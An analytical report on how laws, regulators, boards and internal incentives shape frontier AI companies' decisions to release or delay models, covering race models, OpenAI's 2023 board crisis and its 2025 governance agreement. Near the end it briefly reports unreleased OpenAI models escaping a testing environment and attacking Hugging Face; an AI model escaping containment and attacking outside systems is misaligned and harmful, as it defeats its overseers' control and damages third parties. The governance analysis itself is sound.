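# Outside rules and internal reform of AI companies: what has changed their decisions to release or hold back models

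## What a developer gains and loses by releasing a model

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For each new model, the company makes a deployment decision. It can release the model, restrict it to some customers, delay it, withdraw it, or use it within the company, which is called internal deployment. Much of the harm from a bad decision can fall on people outside the company. Since 2023, legislators, regulators, courts, directors, trustees and the companies' own employees have all tried to change these decisions, with very uneven results.

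### Who takes part in the decision

The researchers who built a model usually want to see it used, and their standing rises if it succeeds. Safety staff test it for dangerous abilities and want time to finish testing and fix the problems they find. Executives answer for revenue, the next funding round and the company's position against its rivals. The board of directors can legally overrule the executives, but directors know mostly what management tells them. Investors want their shares to gain value. Large customers want a better model soon, but one that will not embarrass them or disappear after they have built products on it.

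People do not always follow these tendencies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They stress that the people who run and staff AI companies care how their products affect others, but they analyze companies as if profit were the only motive because that is the worst case for safety.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes OpenAI's 2024 procedure for deciding whether to release a model. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The group decided whether to refer a case to the company's leadership and the board. Leadership made the decision, which the board could veto. The advisory group was the weak point because the chief executive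 appointed its members in consultation with the board, membership rotated every year, and members had no protection from removal. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees to tell it when there was a reason to stop a release.

Venture investors in a startup normally get board seats along with their preferred shares, and through the board they influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, pay, budgets and strategy (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). At a frontier developer, the largest investor may also be a supplier and a customer. In October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, a licence to its technology through 2032, and a promise from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (HotHardware, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). OpenAI has since added a reported $300 billion arrangement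 with Oracle. A company with commitments this large needs revenue on schedule, even if its executives favour caution.

The Microsoft deal also gives a sense of the scale of OpenAI's revenue, 20% of which goes to Microsoft. In April 2026 the two companies capped those payments at $38 billion in total, or 20% of $190 billion in sales. HotHardware reports an estimate that the cap saves OpenAI $97 billion at its current growth rate. If that is right, OpenAI would have paid about $135 billion without the cap, which implies sales of about $675 billion over the life of the arrangement.

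### Who controls the companies

| Developer | Legal form | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation with a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for a majority of board seats; the seven co-founders, for most other shareholder votes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of Alphabet's votes |
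| Meta | Listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Elon Musk |

Control does not match ownership in several of these companies. Musk was to hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after its stock market listing, enough to choose the whole board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At Anthropic, a trust without a financial stake can elect and remove most of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

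OpenAI's nonprofit parent is in a more awkward position, because it has the authority to hold a model back but nearly everything it could spend on its mission depends on the company's value. It received about a quarter of the stock in the October 2025 restructuring. That share has probably shrunk since, because Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still good'* describes a later funding round of up to $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the foundation's interests in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, compared with about $41 million in grants that year.

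OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). The directors of an ordinary company answer to its stockholders, but a PBC's directors must balance several interests. Anthropic lists these as its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public benefit purpose, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* explains that the board decides how much each interest counts and what to report about the good and harm the company does. PBC status therefore helps directors who already want to delay a model justify doing so, but it does much less to make other directors delay one.

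### Four ways to change a decision

A binding rule is a legal duty whose breach carries a penalty, damages or an order to stop. Regulatory oversight is a public authority's power to demand information, inspect, test, investigate or order changes. Board power is the legal authority of directors, trustees or a board committee to appoint, dismiss, approve or veto. Incentive redesign uses pay, equity, promotion or protection for dissent to change what people inside the company gain or lose by their decisions.

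A method of changing release decisions can supply authority to decide, information to decide well, or an incentive to decide differently. In Caputo's account, OpenAI's board had authority but lacked independent information. An engineer who has seen an alarming test result has no authority to act on it. A chief executive may have both authority and information, but also a large shareholding that rewards an early release.

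Outside rules and internal reform can both work by improving information. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation's main task, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. They would place legal duties on large developers rather than on individual models, because technical thresholds go out of date. For example, o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly used too little training compute to meet the threshold in a California bill from that year. Regulating the company also covers risks that exist before any release, such as an insider sabotaging its internal safety systems. Caputo would instead change incentives inside the company so that the board gets honest information, by protecting safety staff from removal, having the board ratify their appointments, and paying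 them from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth.

### A simple model of the release decision

Let B be the company's gain from not waiting, p the chance of serious harm that waiting would prevent, L the loss the company itself would bear if the harm happened, and H the harm to everyone else. The company releases now if

B > pL

while society would prefer it to wait if

p(L + H) > B.

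In an invented example, B is 100, p is 1%, L is 2,000 and H is 20,000. Of B, 70 is the cost of falling behind, the part of the cost of a delay that arises only because rivals do not delay too. The company compares B with its own expected loss of 20 and releases the model. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is 220, so waiting would be better.

With these values, the company and society disagree when p is between about 0.45% and 5%. Below that range both favour release, and above it both favour waiting. New information about the risk may therefore not be enough to change the company's decision. If the safety staff convince the executives that the risk is 3% rather than 1%, the company still favours release, because its expected loss of 60 is less than its gain of 100.

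Suppose a law adds an expected penalty of 15, for example a fine of 30 with an even chance of enforcement. The company's expected loss from releasing now rises to 35, but it still releases, because 100 > 35. If its rivals wait, perhaps because the same law binds them, the 70 disappears and B falls to 30, so the company waits, because 30 < 35. Without the penalty, the company would release even if its rivals waited, because 30 > 20. If the rivals did not wait, the expected penalty would have to exceed 80 to make the company wait.

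Each of the four methods acts on a different part of this comparison:

- A binding rule adds a penalty to the cost of release and, if it covers every rival, reduces B. A rule that makes the company liable for damage moves some of H into L, though only as far as the company can pay. If the 2,000 is already everything it has, liability for the other 20,000 adds nothing. Askell and colleagues note that a company in this position may give too little weight to catastrophic failures.
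- Regulatory oversight mainly improves the estimate of p. A regulator with the power to order changes can also take the decision out of the company's hands.
- Board power changes who makes the comparison. A PBC's directors may count some of H, and in the example they would choose to wait once they gave it more than two-fifths of its full weight.
- Incentive redesign changes the private versions of B and L that each person faces. An executive with a large shareholding gains from an early release and can lose, at worst, the job and the shares.

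This model of the decision leaves out a good deal. B measures the company's gain, which is a poor estimate of what society loses by waiting. Much of what a company loses by falling behind is business that goes to a rival, so society may lose less from a delay than the company does. But customers also go without a better model, and the company's accounts do not record all of that loss. Nobody knows p, and people inside one company will disagree about it. A company can also restrict a model instead of choosing between release and delay. If the danger begins with internal deployment, holding back the public release does not remove it.

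The definition of p also rests on an unstated assumption that somebody uses the time gained by delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines this with an economic model in which safety research accumulates month by month and reduces later danger. Without that accumulation, delay in the model only lengthens exposure to systems that are already dangerous, and competing developers would not slow down, nor would a common rule require them to.

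### What the research on AI races adds

The 70 in the example stands for rivalry, which economists and philosophers have modelled in more detail. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

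Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. In exchange, it takes on an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the added risk when s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. Five teams choose one fifth, and disaster follows 80% of the time. Halving the enmity between two teams leads them to take full precautions. The model has no bystanders, so H plays no part in the result and rivalry alone is enough to produce the danger.

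Askell and colleagues apply the argument to companies that sell products. A company that cuts back on safety work to move faster improves its position relative to its competitors, which gives them a reason to cut back too. But they caution that coming first may be worth little, because a later entrant can borrow from the leader's research and learn from its mistakes with customers and regulators. If so, B is small and companies have little reason to race.

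Safety can also win customers. People pay more for products that work reliably, and unsafe ones bring lawsuits, regulation and a bad name. Anthropic makes a version of this case to investors. Its stock market filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing". In the release model, a developer loses less by waiting if a safer product will sell better later, and the risk to its reputation raises L. Askell and colleagues accept this for companies that take a long view and whose customers can judge what they are buying, but they doubt whether AI is such a market. Customers can hardly assess a complex model in advance, the developer may be overconfident about it, and failures often harm third parties. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also gain from speed, have avoided a race to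 the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces together make them bear more of the cost of failure. Demand for safety probably does a lot to reduce unreliable code and data leaks, which customers notice, but it has little effect on H, which is 20,000 of the 22,000 at stake in the example.

Gan tries to measure how much of the haste comes from rivalry and how much from harm that each developer does not bear. In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% to each developer, of which 2.5 percentage points come from better odds of winning the commercial prize. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 6%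 chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest for the prize lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. Making each developer count all the danger from its own research, but leaving the contest in place, lowers it only to 33%.

These figures are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at the assumed speed, which means part of the result was assumed. Gan also leaves out losses to the public. The finding that the two forces multiply each other seems more reliable, since a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed. The invented penalty of 15 had a similar problem when the rivals kept going.

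Competing firms do not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose their speed from moment to moment, knowing that a disaster would end the profits of both. The danger starts when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper studies. If it is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint, and if it is high, only restraint is stable. So a large enough p can lead firms to hold back without any outside rule when their whole business is at stake. Where p is small, they may still race even if H is enormous.

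The two race models also differ on the effect of developers knowing each other's capabilities, which matters for any rule that forces disclosure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling two teams each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds (again with µ and e at 1), because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, while the firms in the newer model can watch each other and respond. Real developers revise their plans often, so the newer model is probably the better guide to their behavior.

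*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind drove players toward unsafe development in a two-player game. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 0.2 probability of ending after each further round. A stylised game is weak evidence about what a board would do with billions of dollars at stake, but the result fits the idea that much of the pressure on developers comes from what they lose by falling behind.

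### What to ask of a real case

Theory shows the direction of these effects but little about their size in an actual company. Judging their size requires looking at cases, and four questions help in interpreting those cases.

To assess a rule or reform, we first need to know which deployment decision changed, since a new committee or safety policy (a company's own document on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or halts) may not affect any release. We also need to know what caused the change, because companies also delay models when the product is not ready or chips are scarce, and a reform may only coincide with such a delay. A third question is who lost from the change, which may be shareholders, customers who lost access, or an employee who objected and lost a job. The last is whether the change lasted once a rival had released something better or investors had threatened to leave.

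## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Within five days he had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board. It is the best-known test of board power at a frontier developer, and people usually conclude from it that financial interests prevail over a company's mission.

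Much of the detail came out only in 2026, at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, where former directors and executives testified about the events of 2023. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and the company of abandoning their charitable purpose. Musk owns a competitor, and his lawyers chose many of the documents now public, so the record favours his side.

### What the board controlled

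OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money in return for a capped share of the profits. The nonprofit's board kept final authority over that arm and chose its own successors (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*). Investors could not vote the directors out or sue them for neglecting profits. Three of the six directors were independent and held no equity, so they would not share in any profit from an early release.

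The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat and no votes. It could block a merger or a change of corporate structure, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. It could also decline to invest again. Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see that figure before they invested as much as $10 billion more.

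### What the directors had not known

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that nobody told them beforehand and that they found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this extremely concerning, while Toner said she was used to the board not being well informed. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about this launch. His reply is reasonable on the model's risk but poor on oversight, because directors cannot object to a launch they have not heard of.

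In January 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman asked whether he had a preference, and Nadella said the sooner the better. The answer may have changed nothing, because Altman was already aiming for the end of the month. Still, Microsoft got to comment on the timing, although it was an investor without votes. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's directors, who had full legal control, had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT existed.

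OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before launch. Murati testified that Altman once incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. McCauley gave a similar account about GPT-4 Turbo, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Musk's lawyers also raised complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 before it went through the review.

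Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he gathered his evidence in a 52-page document (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner testified that there was "no single cause", and that the directors were concerned about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

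Relations on the board had also soured. Toner had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. Altman then falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

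### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors told Murati of their decision on Thursday evening, which gave her less than a day to prepare to become interim chief executive. On Friday, she called Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon, California time. They published a statement immediately afterward. The statement (OpenAI, 2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He, the head of research and several other researchers resigned within hours.

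By Saturday the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman back. That evening Microsoft told Altman it had the papers ready for a new subsidiary where he could continue his work. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff of 700 and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $36 million per person.

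The employees had a more immediate reason to worry about money. OpenAI had been about to arrange a sale of staff equity that valued the company at more than $80 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering chips and AI, estimated that key employees' holdings were worth over $10 million each and expected the dismissal to stop the sale.

On Monday nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the board, according to Fan and Nguyen. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had positions for everyone. They also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever later testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. At some point after the dismissal, the remaining directors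 met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI.

Nadella said publicly on Monday that he wanted changes in OpenAI's governance and complained that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). On Tuesday he helped choose the new directors. Altman, who was negotiating his return, texted possible names to Microsoft's executives. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified in 2026 that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views.

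OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, who became chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman got no seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, judged that Microsoft had done very well. Microsoft soon got a nonvoting seat, which it later gave up. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later joined the board, and Altman rejoined it in 2024.

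### Money or bad preparation

Much evidence suggests that financial interests decided the outcome. In January 2023, Microsoft's president had told its board to expect a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. OpenAI's employees stood to lose the largest payday of their lives. Microsoft and the employees together reversed the directors' decision, although the directors had the legal right to make it.

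The witnesses' accounts are harder to reconcile with a financial motive. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, signed the letter because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati testified that Altman sowed chaos and was at times deceptive with her, yet she wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, had helped to organize the dismissal. However, a few witnesses cannot speak for 670 people, and few people would admit under oath that they acted for money.

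The other explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They had 52 pages of evidence but gave the public only one sentence of explanation. Nadella testified that he never got a more specific one, and he called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", GeekWire reported from the trial. Microsoft had an obvious interest in criticizing the board, but Murati, who shared many of the directors' complaints about Altman, also had to press them for a fuller justification. They had made her interim chief executive without making sure that she supported the dismissal, and they replaced her after two days. The directors presumably kept the plan secret because Altman could have rallied staff and investors if he had heard of it, but the secrecy also meant that nobody outside the board was ready to defend the decision.

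I would not choose between these explanations, and the timing suggests why they belong together.

If the board had convincingly explained over the first weekend what Altman had done, it might have kept Murati and some of the senior staff on its side. By Monday, employees could leave together and expect Microsoft to compensate them for their equity, while staying meant giving up the share sale over a dispute that nobody had explained to them. A better explanation would by then have had to persuade each of them to give up millions of dollars.

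Neither the directors' statement nor Toner's account identifies a release that the directors wanted to stop, although "money beats mission" implies that they were defending the mission against a particular commercial decision. ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo came up at the trial as examples of things Altman had failed to tell people or had told them incorrectly. The staff never had to choose between a cautious plan and a profitable one for a model, so their revolt is weak evidence of how they would treat a board that delayed one model and gave a safety reason.

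### Why dismissal is a poor way to stop a release

A board can stop a release by dismissing the chief executive only if it knows about the release in time and appoints a successor who would decide differently. OpenAI's board did not know about ChatGPT's release in time. Murati, the successor it chose, already ran research, product and safety and had led the development of ChatGPT, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. There was no obvious reason to expect her to release models more slowly.

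Dismissing a chief executive can also put the company's survival at risk. In the invented example used earlier, an early release brings the company a gain of 100 and an expected loss to everyone of 220, a net harm of 120. Suppose the directors value the company's survival at 1,000 and see a one-in-four chance that the dismissal will destroy it. The expected loss from dismissal is then 250, which is more than the 120 it would prevent, so the directors should let the release go ahead even though they think it harmful. If they could veto that one release instead, the only downside would be the delay. A chief executive who can do the same calculation knows that the directors will not carry out a threat of dismissal over anything short of a disaster.

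Microsoft's offer weakened the threat further. Employees normally have a reason to stay at a company because they forfeit part of their equity if they leave early. Once Microsoft was ready to match what they would lose, OpenAI's employees no longer had that reason to stay, and their wish to protect the equity's value turned them against the board. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. With Altman and most of the staff, it could have continued much the same work in a subsidiary where the nonprofit's directors had no authority. The directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff, and the dismissal might not have delayed any models.

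### How *Musk v. Altman* ended

Musk asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to OpenAI's charitable arm and to remove Altman and Brockman. He also asked it to unwind the for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and the claim against Microsoft failed as a result.

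The jurors took less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). They found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates for his claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. All those dates precede the dismissal, so the verdict did not depend on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, and the court made no finding on whether he had misled the board. Musk said he would appeal.

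The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals cannot be relied on to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Musk had waited years to sue and had a rival company to promote. State attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose without either problem, and two of them negotiated terms with OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring.

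## The agreement with two attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to take its business out of the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the company, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy groups, points out that this would have left the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to change the plan. The restructuring they allowed in October 2025 preserves a committee of the nonprofit's board that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

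### Why two states had a say

Unlike most startups, OpenAI had to ask state attorneys general before changing its legal structure, because its parent is a charity. A charity has no shareholders who could sue if its directors gave away its assets or sold them too cheaply, so state law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting those assets.

Delaware had authority because OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit there in 2015. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) therefore identifies the beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California had authority because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.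 The memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI cites a state law that makes the attorney general responsible for protecting such assets, even when the charity is incorporated in another state.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. She coordinated with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The two offices then spent months negotiating the details. California's memorandum is dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" on nearly the same terms the next day.

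The attorneys general got these terms without having to win a lawsuit, because OpenAI wanted the restructuring and an objection from either state could have tied it up in court. But a state can use that kind of leverage only once. After the restructuring closed, the attorneys general had to rely on what OpenAI had signed and on their general powers over charities.

Not For Private Gain compare the result with what came before it and with OpenAI's first proposal:

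| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's powers | Appoints and can remove the PBC's directors; approval right over safety and security |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
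| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | $130 billion, or 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The paper concludes that the agreed structure is much better than the proposed one but significantly worse than the original. That seems fair, although Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 showed how little the nonprofit's directors could do even with the much broader powers they had then.

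### Control of the directors

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the PBC. As long as it keeps these shares, only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove directors, and the PBC needs its written approval to change the mission or sell the company.

The PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders could use this power against a director who keeps delaying model releases, but for now that would be difficult. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against the removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favor it. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement.

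### A ban on weighing shareholders' money

In most decisions, the PBC's directors balance shareholders' interests against the mission, as directors of any PBC do. On safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

In the invented example from the first section, an early release brings the company a gain of 100 and the public an expected loss of 200. Directors who had to ignore the company's gain would delay the release.

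But a director can present the cost of falling behind as a risk to the mission. Suppose the director thinks a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, adding 1.5 percentage points to the chance of the same harm. The public's expected loss from waiting is then 300, more than the 200 that waiting prevents, so the same rule favors release. OpenAI's leaders already make related arguments. Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki have written that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director could sincerely hold such a view, and it would be hard to prove that the real motive was money.

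One clause addresses rivalry by requiring the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but notes that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

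### The committee's veto

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Altman was one of the first members, and the committee made recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was telling governments that the SSC could delay a major release until its safety concerns were resolved.

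OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could already veto a release, and the agreement with the attorneys general protected that veto from the company's restructuring. According to the memorandum, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safeguards, up to and including halting a release. The agreement required the SSC to remain a committee of the nonprofit, and the public benefit corporation to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over safety and security. OpenAI must also tell California in advance of any material change to the SSC's authority.

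The SSC can also stop a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. This is useful because a safety policy covers only the dangers people foresaw when writing it, and executives cannot answer an SSC objection by showing that the model is within those thresholds.

The SSC's powers before a release are less clear. The memorandum gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", which suggests that it also oversees training and testing, but the text mentions halting only releases. A veto over releases could not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

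The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee cannot sit on the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC), but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. This partly fixes the problem of 2022, when directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. However, it does not help the chair find information that management keeps from the PBC's board.

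### What the attorneys general get to see

Senior PBC executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its special shares or a move out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to review these plans at the nonprofit's expense. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

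None of these notice clauses requires OpenAI to tell the attorneys general before it releases a model, or when the SSC objects to one, so an official who relies on them alone may learn of a release when the public does.

### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026, that the SSC had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for information or data before a final review had delayed models many other times (transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

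The SSC delayed several models, apparently without a dispute. This is better evidence than anything from the 2023 dismissal that a board can change deployment decisions. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, because a committee with an approval right can hold up a release just by saying it has not seen enough.

Still, the public doesn't know which models the SSC delayed or for how long. A week's delay to finish a test would do OpenAI very little harm, while three months could let a competitor take its customers. The lack of pushback might mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything that would do the company much harm. Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work in a case against OpenAI.

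Kolter had chaired the SSC for more than a year before the restructuring, and in the quoted testimony he does not say when the delays took place. If both formal requests came before October 2025, they show that the committee worked but not that the agreement with the attorneys general changed anything.

### Who sits on the board and who works for it

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the PBC's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique published a year after the agreement. When these nine decide whether the nonprofit should remove a PBC director, they are judging themselves or a close colleague. To address this conflict, the memorandum provides for annual training in which the PBC's compliance chief and outside lawyers teach them the duties they owe to each board.

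Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. The memorandum requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's outside interests are a problem.

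The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Its known hires work on grants and general operations. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the nonprofit's oversight role. But if these few part-time directors have no staff, they must rely on the company's account of its models, which is the weakness Caputo identified in OpenAI's 2024 procedure.

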